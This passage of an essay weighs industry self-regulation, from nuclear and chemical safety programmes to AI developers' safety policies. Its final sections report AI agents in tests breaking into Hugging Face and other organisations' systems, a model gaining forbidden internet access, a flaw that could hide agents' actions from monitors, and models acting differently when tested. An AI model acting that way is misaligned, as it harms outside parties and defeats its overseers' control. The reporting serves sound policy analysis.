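- *The insurer.* INPO sends its reports to the utilities' own property insurer, and a plant's rating affects what its owner pays. Jack Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about the US nuclear regulator, says a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.
- *The regulator.* The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspects the same plants and can fine their owners. INPO has twice shown it an assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown.
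- *A law on shared liability.* Under the Price-Anderson Act, every reactor operator helps to pay for a large accident at any one of them. Devanney considers this the reason that operators began to police each other.

The nuclear industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) without an order from Congress, and the operators pay for it themselves. But their incentive came partly from the law, which made each operator liable for the others' accidents.

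In *Hostages of Each Other*, the main study of INPO, Rees credits the institute with transforming nuclear safety. He bases this judgement on a detailed history, because a statistical comparison is hardly possible. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that when nearly every company in an industry joins a programme at the same time, no non-members remain for comparison.

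INPO and the regulator also missed problems. In the autumn of 2001, NRC inspectors were so worried about corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio that they drafted an emergency order to shut it down. Senior officials held off, partly to avoid hurting the plant's finances, according to a report by the NRC's inspector general described in SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*. When workers inspected the reactor in February 2002, they found that leaking fluid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor vessel's steel.

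INPO's methods also have a drawback for the public, which cannot read its reports. INPO told GAO that publishing them would make plant staff less candid, which is plausible. But about a dozen times over two years, the NRC decided against issuing a public warning because INPO had already told the industry about the problem privately. People living near the plants may not have known about these problems.

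After the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill in 2010, a national commission suggested that oil companies set up a body similar to the nuclear industry's. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* describes the proposed body as a supplement to government regulation, which is how the nuclear one had worked.

### Chemicals and the Responsible Care programme

The American chemical industry's equivalent of Three Mile Island came in 1984, when gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In 1989 the industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that every member had to adopt.

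The programme recommended more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. A company had to work on reducing its waste, for instance, but could choose by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year on a form signed by its chief executive, and no outsider had to check the answers. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that ignored the programme, but it never did so in the programme's first decade.

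In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox saw that this made Responsible Care a good test of whether companies will police themselves when nobody can punish them. Shame, new values and shared advice might be enough to improve members' behaviour. Or a heavily polluting company could join to improve its reputation and change nothing. Outsiders would then find it harder to identify the worst polluters, since every member would display the same badge.

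They compared members with non-members, using the emissions reports that American factories must file. Their data covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. A pound of arsenic does more harm than a pound of alcohol, so they weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They then estimated how much pollution to expect from a facility of a given size and industry, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

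Companies that joined were already dirtier than expected. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members, with a yearly difference of about 6 per cent of the typical spread between companies (coefficient −0.045, p < 0.01). When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, members still improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. They therefore put more weight on the finding that the programme did not speed up members' improvement than on the possibility that it slowed it.

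The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half in this period, but improvement sped up after 1990 mostly among companies outside the programme. Non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 for members. The overall fall is therefore not proof that the programme worked. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention towards companies that had not joined, in which case it did some good unintentionally. Praise for INPO calls for similar caution, because no comparison between members and non-members exists in its case.

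Later research mostly made the programme look worse at reducing pollution. The first study could be misleading because companies choose whether to join, and those that do may differ from the rest in ways the data don't show. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this by using factors that affect whether a company joins but should not directly affect pollution at a particular plant, such as conditions at the company's other plants. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with an equivalent plant outside the programme. Plants in their sample were cutting pollution by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase is equivalent to roughly four years of cuts.

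### Why accidents fell and pollution did not

The same two economists found a very different result for accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 of these accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 per cent.

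That figure is probably too high. Members' plants had more accidents than other plants, 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12. The estimate, which is significant only at the 10 per cent level, implies that without the programme they would have had about 4.3, almost four times the rate of non-members. A second method, which matched each member's plant with a similar one outside the programme, gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The researchers value even this smaller reduction at $180m a year in avoided losses, or about $170,000 for each member's plant.

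The same companies kept their promise to reduce accidents but broke their promise to cut pollution. In slides on their paper *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the difference to who gains. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant, raises its insurance costs and exposes it to lawsuits, and managers can prevent many accidents fairly cheaply by being more attentive. Cutting pollution often means rebuilding the production process. Several of the chemicals involved were unregulated, so a company gained little when it stopped releasing them.

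This is close to the distinction between safety that protects the firm and safety that protects the public, observed among the same members of one programme. A voluntary code seems to have helped companies do what was already in their interest, but it did not get them to pay for other people's benefit.

The programme did protect its members' share prices when another chemical company had an accident. Barnett and King found that before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3 per cent of their value. The loss rose to about 1.1 per cent after Bhopal and became negligible once Responsible Care existed. Non-members benefited as much as members. So companies can protect a shared reputation by reassuring people as well as by reducing the danger. An accident harms people living nearby whether or not investors blame the rest of the industry for it.

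The industry responded to its critics by changing the programme. It told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that it had replaced the old codes with a modernised management system. Companies had been assessing themselves, but from 2005 the industry required members to obtain certification from an outside auditor. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that, on average, certification had no detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either, in a sample of 1,136 facilities.

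Both studies could have missed a small benefit, but their results are discouraging for anyone who expects outside audits alone to change behaviour. King and Lenox had suggested that self-regulation needs well-informed outsiders who can impose penalties. An auditor may check that a company has a system for managing pollution without checking how much it pollutes, and may have no power to make it stop.

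### Cars

Car buyers have a stronger reason to care about safety than people who buy chemicals, because they will ride in the car. Carmakers still found safety hard to sell. Ford advertised padded dashboards and optional seat belts in 1956, and when Chevrolet outsold it that year, many in the industry concluded that safety did not sell. That conclusion was hasty, because Chevrolet had other attractions. In the mid-1970s, General Motors offered airbags as an option and sold only about 10,000 cars with them.

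In 1966, Congress let the federal government set safety standards for all new cars, and in 1968 the government began requiring front seat belts in them. But only about one driver in seven wore a belt in the early 1980s, and use rose after states began to require it. The mandate on manufacturers was not enough, because customers also undervalued their own safety.

Published crash tests let buyers compare how well cars protected people. The federal government began releasing results in the late 1970s, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, later added harder tests. In 2012 it introduced a test in which only the driver's-side front corner of the car hits a barrier. Most of the first 11 cars tested did badly, including some expensive ones, and manufacturers redesigned their cars to do better, though no law required it. But some manufacturers focused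 on strengthening the side being tested. When the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs in 2016, all with good driver's-side ratings, only one would have earned a good rating.

Buyers reward safety when somebody they trust measures it, and manufacturers supply roughly what the test measures. A rating that covers only a car's occupants gives the manufacturer no reason to protect pedestrians. A fault may also hurt a competitor more than the company responsible. Barnett and King cite research which found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more market value than the company that made them.

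### Cybersecurity

Companies spend around $200bn a year on cybersecurity, by industry estimates, because an attack can stop their work or expose their secrets. They have less reason to protect information whose loss would mostly hurt someone else.

In 2017 thieves stole the personal details of about 147 million people from Equifax, a credit-reporting company, through a flaw that could have been fixed about two months earlier. Most of the victims had never chosen to deal with Equifax, which sells reports about them to lenders, so they could not take their business elsewhere. Equifax settled with American regulators for at least $575m, or about $3.90 per victim. In 2024 attackers entered Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments, through a system that did not require a second proof of identity at login, one of the cheapest and best-known safeguards. The breach affected about 190 million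 people and left pharmacies across the country struggling to process prescriptions.

Boiler insurance helped prevent accidents, but the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, concluded in 2021 that cyber insurance had improved security less than policymakers had hoped. Insurers lacked good data on which precautions worked, and while the business was profitable they competed by asking customers few questions. This changed when ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, began to cost insurers a lot. They raised prices, and many started to refuse customers who did not require a second proof of identity at login. Insurers can push companies to take basic precautions, but they did so mainly after large losses of their own.

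A boiler inspector also has an easier job than a cyber insurer, because steel corrodes the same way every year, while attackers look for whatever the last inspection missed.

### What made companies change

Safety spread furthest where someone could both inspect a company and penalize it for carelessness. Boiler insurers could do both with the owners they insured. INPO could inspect nuclear plants, and the insurer and the regulator could penalize them. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program could at first do neither. It added auditors in 2005, which gave outsiders a better view of the companies but apparently did not make pollution much more costly for the polluter.

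Inspection matters less when an accident would hurt the company itself. Chemical companies probably reduced accidents under a programme that nobody enforced. They had a financial reason to do so, and the programme drew their chief executives' attention to safety.

Five cases cannot prove a general pattern, particularly when the industries differ in so many ways. They are also a poor test of whether economic incentives alone are enough, because law was involved in all five. Even King and Lenox's study of voluntary action relied on emissions figures that companies had to publish. The boiler insurers of the 1860s came closest to working without a common rule, and they later helped write one.

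### How AI differs

There are few leading AI developers, which should make it easier for them to watch one another. Their chief executives could meet in one room, as the nuclear executives do. But American electric utilities hardly competed, because the government regulated their business. A utility that closed a reactor for repairs lost money but kept its customers, while an AI developer that delays a model may also lose customers to a faster rival. The developer also has more to hide from competitors who inspect it. These differences seriously complicate proposals to give AI a standards body like INPO. Antitrust law is another difficulty, since it can restrict the penalties that competitors agree to impose on each other.

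AI also changes faster than reactors or boilers. INPO could visit a reactor every 17 months and find much the same machine, and boiler engineers could take eight years to get from the 1906 accident to a full code. An AI developer may release several models between two such visits. Inspectors would have to either work continuously inside the company or examine how it tests and controls its systems in general, the kind of checking that did little for Responsible Care.

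AI buyers are in a similar position to car buyers before crash tests. Published tests could help them choose a reliable chatbot, and developers would probably improve whatever the tests measured. Dangers to people who neither build nor buy the AI are harder to measure this way. A car behaves much the same in a laboratory as on the road, but an AI system may behave differently when it detects a test.

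AI is most like nuclear power in the size of the possible harm. Congress made every nuclear operator share the cost of a disaster because one company could not pay for it. AI developers have no such arrangement, and insurers would find it hard to build one from experience because there are almost no past AI catastrophes to study. By contrast, there were about 90 boiler explosions a year to learn from in the 1850s.

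## Safety commitments and what became of them

AI developers, like the chemical companies in Responsible Care, wrote safety rules for themselves before any law required them to. What happened to those rules tests the strong version of the claim, because a company would have little reason to go back on a safety promise if safety were always profitable. Broken promises make news far more often than kept ones, so the famous cases need to be read alongside studies that scored many promises at once.

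### How frontier safety policies spread

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit outside the industry, came up with the idea that developers should commit in advance to stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. In September 2023, Anthropic became the first major AI company to publish such a policy. It based its Responsible Scaling Policy on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic committed not to deploy a model that showed certain dangerous abilities, or train a stronger one, until the safeguards for that level were ready.

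OpenAI published a similar policy in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish such policies before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. Four more companies joined later. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 companies besides Anthropic that had adopted such a policy by March 2026. On that count, at least eight of the 20 signatories had not.

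The best evidence for a race to the top comes from Anthropic (2026), which says that its safety policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones "within a few months". OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind took eight. Anthropic adds that the principles behind these policies helped to shape laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice, which have started to require developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Lawmakers also drew on voluntary practice when they regulated steam boilers.

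Governments may deserve some of the credit, as Dubach suggested. The British government was already advocating such policies in 2023, as Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* acknowledges. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in February 2025, the month of the deadline agreed in Seoul. No law required them to, but missing a deadline they had accepted in front of several governments would have been embarrassing.

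The spread of an actual safeguard is better evidence than the spread of a policy document, which is easy to copy. Anthropic built classifiers to meet its own standard for chemical and biological weapons. These programs check what users ask and what the model answers, and block dangerous material. Some other companies have since added similar classifiers. Classifiers use computing power and sometimes block harmless questions, so a company that adopts them accepts these drawbacks. Rivals may have copied Anthropic, or they may have reached the same conclusion from their own tests.

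### Six promises

The table lists the best-known cases in which a developer dropped, weakened or was late with a safety commitment.

| Commitment | What happened | Company's stated reason | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018: stop competing with a safer project that is close to AGI | Missing from the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 | None for this clause in particular | Changed beliefs and competition |
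| OpenAI, 2023: give a safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured | The team reportedly never got it, and OpenAI disbanded the team within a year | None at the time | Cost |
| OpenAI, 2023: apply set safeguards to high-risk models | A 2025 clause lets OpenAI adjust them if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | The rival's release may already have changed the risk | Competition |
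| Google, 2023: publish safety reports on major new models | The first report on Gemini 2.5 Pro came 22 days after release | The release was experimental | Competition over speed |
| xAI, 2024: publish a safety framework by February 2025 | A draft came on time and the final version six months later | None | Low priority |
| Anthropic, 2023: pause if safeguards fall behind | Dropped in February 2026 | A lone pause could make the world less safe | Competition, made worse by politics |

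The last column is a judgement. Companies seldom publish the discussions that lead to such decisions, and several motives usually point the same way.

### OpenAI's charter

OpenAI promised in its charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years. In a later statement of its plans, OpenAI presented this clause and a cap on its shareholders' returns as ways to align its incentives with a good outcome. Both were meant to stop the company from racing for profit. OpenAI gave up the cap when it restructured in 2025.

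The promise was always easy to avoid, because OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious, how close the rival was to AGI and whether the rival was ahead. OpenAI would not have to step aside as long as it believed that it was winning or that its rivals were careless. The charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, which is difficult to combine with being ready to stop.

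In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles that do not include the clause. Altman wrote instead that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is a prediction that OpenAI will cooperate, without a stated condition that would require it to. Euronews (2026) reported the change as the end of the promise to step aside, although the charter was still on OpenAI's website in June.

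Altman did not explain why the clause was missing, but he described a change of view. He now thinks the main danger is that a few companies will control superintelligence, and he wants to put AI "in the hands of as many people as possible". Someone who believes this has a sincere reason not to help a single project reach AGI first, but the belief is also more profitable for a company that sells AI to the public. No rival has publicly claimed OpenAI's help under the clause, so nobody can say whether OpenAI would have kept its word.

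### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would try to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Laptop Mag's *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan* (2024) quotes OpenAI's pledge to dedicate "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date to this effort".

OpenAI's safety team never received the computing power it was promised, according to people familiar with its work who spoke to Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. By Quartz's summary of their account, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and the team's share never came close to 20 per cent. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* reports, second-hand, a New Yorker investigation's figure of 1 to 2 per cent. OpenAI disbanded the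 team in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz's request for comment.

OpenAI's pledge to give its Superalignment team 20 per cent of its computing power over four years was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. One source said OpenAI never made clear whether the team would get 20 per cent in each of the four years or 5 per cent a year.

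- If the team got 20 units a year, its share of the total would fall from 20 per cent in the first year to 2.5 per cent in the fourth.
- If it got 5 units a year, its share would fall from 5 per cent to 0.6 per cent.

A share of 1 or 2 per cent would therefore be too low for the first year under either interpretation, but the promise is so vague that even the people it was meant to help would find it hard to enforce.

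The most likely explanation is that OpenAI did not have enough chips for everything it wanted to do, and a chip running safety experiments cannot serve customers or train the next product. When Leike left, he said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). Internal politics may also have contributed, since Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023. By August 2024, several more of OpenAI's safety researchers had left.

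This case counts against the strong version more directly than the charter does. The team's research apparently lost out to products when both needed the same chips. The research was supposed to protect the public from systems that did not yet exist, so no customer would have noticed its absence.

### A clause about rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI changed its frontier safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

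A reasonable argument for such a clause is that if anyone can already get dangerous instructions from a rival's model, blocking them in ChatGPT protects few people and sends customers to the less careful company. The argument is weaker when each system adds its own danger, such as the risk that a model might escape its developer's control.

Adding the clause broke no promise, but it weakened OpenAI's other promises, because the least careful developer able to build such a system can now give OpenAI grounds to relax them. The clause is almost by definition a response to competition, since only a rival's behaviour can activate it. Anthropic had added a similar exception to its policy six months earlier.

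### Late documents from Google and xAI

In July 2023, Google and six other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to publish "reports for all new significant model public releases". Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without such a report. It published a short report, called a model card, on 16 April and a longer technical report later that month. Google explained that the release was experimental and said it had tested the model for safety.

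The commitment set no deadline, so Google was late rather than in clear breach. But the public could already use the model, and outsiders could not check the tests while its use was spreading. In August 2025, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments. Google probably did not want to hold back a leading model until the report was ready. Saving money can't have been the reason, because writing a report costs almost nothing compared with training a model. If Google did put speed first, this is a small example of how the value of a fast release can outweigh even a very cheap safety measure.

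xAI signed the Seoul commitments and published a draft framework in February 2025, on time. The draft applied only to future systems, and xAI said it would publish a revised version within three months. It published the final framework on 20 August, more than three months after that second deadline. In the meantime, in July, it had released Grok 4, its most capable model so far.

xAI gave no public reason for the delay. Again, the cost of a document can't explain it, and other companies in the same race met the same deadline. Low priority is a better explanation than competition. This matters for the theory of a race to the top, because xAI could see what its rivals had published and evidently felt little commercial pressure to match them quickly.

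### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's promise was the most demanding of the six. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the safety procedures for a model's level. It told the British government that this was perhaps the most notable part of the policy. Anthropic still described the version in force until February 2026, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels".

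The pledge weakened in stages before Anthropic dropped it:

- *September 2023.* Anthropic wrote that the danger posed by other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose one. Williams and Freund note a single narrow exception, for an extreme emergency such as a clearly bad actor whose recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe.
- *October 2024.* The second version widened the exception. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of the danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then also press the US government to regulate.
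- *March 2025.* Anthropic had promised to define the tests for AI Safety Level 4 before it trained a model that needed Level 3 safeguards. It dropped this promise, explaining that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups. It switched on the Level 3 safeguards two months later.
- *May 2025.* Anthropic narrowed the Level 3 security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that the dangers at that level did not depend much on such thefts.
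- *February 2026.* Version 3.0 removed the pledge to pause.

Each of the earlier changes had a plausible technical reason. But they all made the policy easier to satisfy, and most came as Anthropic's models were approaching the next threshold.

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The much stronger security needed to stop government-backed thieves moved from the first list to the second. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added two requirements for itself. It must regularly produce a Risk Report explaining why the benefits of its models justify their risks, and it must publish a list of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments.

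### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gives competition as its main reason for changing the policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that the more careful companies could then no longer study how to make AI safe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Futurism reported. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen when it made the change.

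Anthropic also gives reasons for the change that have less to do with rivals. The old policy assumed that tests would show when a model had become dangerous. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. With evidence this unclear, a company would find it hard to persuade a government that everyone must stop.

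Politics made the problem worse. Anthropic had hoped that governments would act once models crossed its thresholds, but found them giving more weight to competitiveness and economic growth. A single company may also be unable to put some of the safeguards in place alone. RAND says that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

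Williams and Freund also say that the old policy rewarded Anthropic for not finding danger. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would commit the company publicly to very expensive safeguards or a pause. The people assessing the model therefore had a reason to conclude that it was still just below the threshold.

These reasons overlap, but judging by the new policy, competition explains the change best. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its competitors can show that they have contained the risk. If the cost of safeguards or doubts about the tests were the whole problem, Anthropic would have no reason to make its promise depend on competitors, because careful rivals do not make security cheaper or tests more accurate. Politics comes second, since a common rule would have removed the competitive problem.

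None of this shows whether Anthropic acted from conscience or for profit, because a company with either motive could give the same explanation for not stopping alone.

### Would a lone pause make things worse?

Anthropic defends itself with a claim about what its rivals would do, but that claim is stronger than the models of restraint support. In Gan's model, a developer that slows down alone still makes a catastrophe less likely, though it puts itself at a disadvantage.

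However, Gan treats all three developers as equally careful. A developer that paused alone could still do harm if it was much safer than those that overtook it, or if its safety research and its influence on governments depended on staying near the front. Anthropic believes both about itself, but any of its rivals could make the same claims.

Williams and Freund reply that a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and might have prompted governments or rivals to act. A report admitting that the risk is unacceptable would not have the same effect if the company released the model anyway. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. They say that if, as Anthropic argues, only a rule for everyone can solve the problem, the company should campaign harder for one.

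The same critics ended up more favourable than they began. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, partly because the exception for rivals made the pledge conditional. They describe three choices: Anthropic could keep the pledge, pause and fall behind; keep the pledge and use the exception, which would give it a reason to play down the extra risk; or drop the pledge and explain why. They think the third was the best. But many people had understood the pledge as binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them. Some of those people now trust its other commitments less.

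For the strong version of the claim, the timing of the decision matters more than its honesty. Anthropic gave up the pledge before it ever had to pause, because it expected to lose too much by pausing. The company was founded on concern about AI safety and had more reason than most to protect its reputation for caution, yet it concluded that it could not keep this promise without a common rule.

### What remains of the pledge

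Anthropic's remaining commitments work somewhat like the conditional promises in Han and colleagues' simulation, where developers are careful only with partners that have made the same promise. They cover three situations:

- *Anthropic has a clear lead.* It will delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes its lead is significant.
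- *All its competitors are careful.* It will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.
- *A competitor finds a better safeguard.* It will make a significant effort to match the safeguard if the cost is comparable or lower, but will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

This list does not include a close race with one careless competitor, where the temptation to cut safety work is strongest. Anthropic also says it will often lack the information to know whether the situations on the list apply.

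The third commitment puts the race to the top in writing, and limits it to safeguards that are cheap enough.

Anthropic has softened the change a little since then. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. By July, version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* said the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. These changes keep the option of pausing open, but a company does not need a policy in order to pause voluntarily.

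### Promises that companies kept

Developers have also kept promises, including some that cost them money. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its Level 3 safeguards to a new model as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for them, although it could not show that it had. In July 2025 OpenAI also applied its safeguards for high biological risk to ChatGPT Agent without definitive evidence that the system was that dangerous.

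In late 2025 Anthropic promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Five weeks after publishing its first list of safety goals, it announced that it had met two of them. (These were modest goals. One was to launch some ambitious security research projects, and the other was to finish an internal report.)

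Anthropic has also reported its own failures. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had completed one set of tests three days late and had left basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities out of some tests. The disclosure is to the company's credit, since outsiders would have found most of these lapses difficult to discover, but it was the company itself that judged their risk to be minimal. Anthropic then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval led to rushed work.

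None of the promises that developers kept required them to let a rival get ahead for long. Anthropic says it could introduce its Level 3 safeguards on its own "at reasonable costs", but it does not expect this to remain true at higher levels. The record so far is consistent with companies keeping safety promises when the burden is moderate and reconsidering them when it is high.

### Scoring the promises

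Individual cases can't show how often companies keep their commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored the sixteen companies that had signed the eight commitments the White House first announced in 2023. It used a detailed rubric based on the commitments and awarded points for what each company had publicly disclosed about its behaviour.

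The average score in this count, which covered all the promises of one kind, was 53 per cent, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83 per cent. OpenAI also supplies half of the cases in the table of broken and weakened promises, but it attracts more scrutiny than most companies and has made more promises that people remember.

The lowest scores were for protecting model weights. The average was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54 per cent. The scoring method probably explains why scores were so low for a measure that protects the company itself. A company that protects its weights well but publishes nothing about how it does so scores zero. Because the scores depend on both behaviour and disclosure, they can't distinguish a company that broke its commitment from one that kept it without publishing the details. Wang and colleagues recommend that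 companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. The index covers what companies do, whether or not they promised to do it. For the December 2025 edition, the institute collected evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, and a panel of independent experts then gave each company a letter grade. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, including Meta and xAI, got a D or slightly lower.

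The marks depend on the experts' opinions and on indicators chosen by an organisation with strong views about the danger of AI. The gaps between companies are still informative, because all eight sell similar products and could have copied the leaders' practices. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had improved slightly since the July edition, but the companies near the bottom remained far behind.

No company got more than a D for existential safety, which covers plans for preventing extremely capable AI from causing a catastrophe. Such plans mostly protect the public, so a sceptic of economic incentives would predict this result. But nobody yet knows what a good plan would look like, so the low marks may partly reflect how hard the problem is.

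## What developers did after the incidents of 2026

When the experts gave those low marks, the accidents that the plans covered had not yet happened. A small one happened in July 2026. While OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, the AI agents in the test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Business Standard explains that these models had fewer safeguards than the ones OpenAI sells, because the company wanted to measure their full capabilities. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, as Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

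OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company's investigation found evidence that its training may have encouraged some of the agents' behaviour. In the same month, Anthropic reviewed its tests and found three cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' live systems without permission. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

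The victims were outsiders, so these incidents tested whether developers would pay for safety measures that protect the public. The test is imperfect because agents that can break into another company's computers also endanger their developer's. Both companies describe what they did next as their own decision.

### What OpenAI stopped

Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It let each kind of work resume only after checking it separately. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results.

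A second worry arose on 7 August, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the "Critical" level in its frontier safety policy. A model at this level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no leading developer had previously slowed one of its own models over cyber risk.

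The delay was short. OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was at the Critical level and judged it safe enough to release. At first, only a small group of testers would get access to its most advanced cyber abilities.

OpenAI has not published a total cost, but it says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It reports that this monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

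That is a substantial alignment tax, and OpenAI took it on though no law required it. Leike once thought a performance tax of even 10 per cent might be prohibitive, but he was referring to a product that customers could compare with a rival's. Much of OpenAI's tax falls on research that customers never see. Customers will bear some of it, because OpenAI also monitors Astra in use and warns that the checks may interrupt legitimate work.

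Some evidence suggests that the safety work helped. OpenAI built a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. However, OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, and it credits Astra's behaviour to several long-running projects, so the improvement can't be attributed to the pause alone.

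The new precautions also did not prevent the next incident. In September one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts the pause at 11 days. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked.

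Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, reported weaknesses they had found earlier in the year in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

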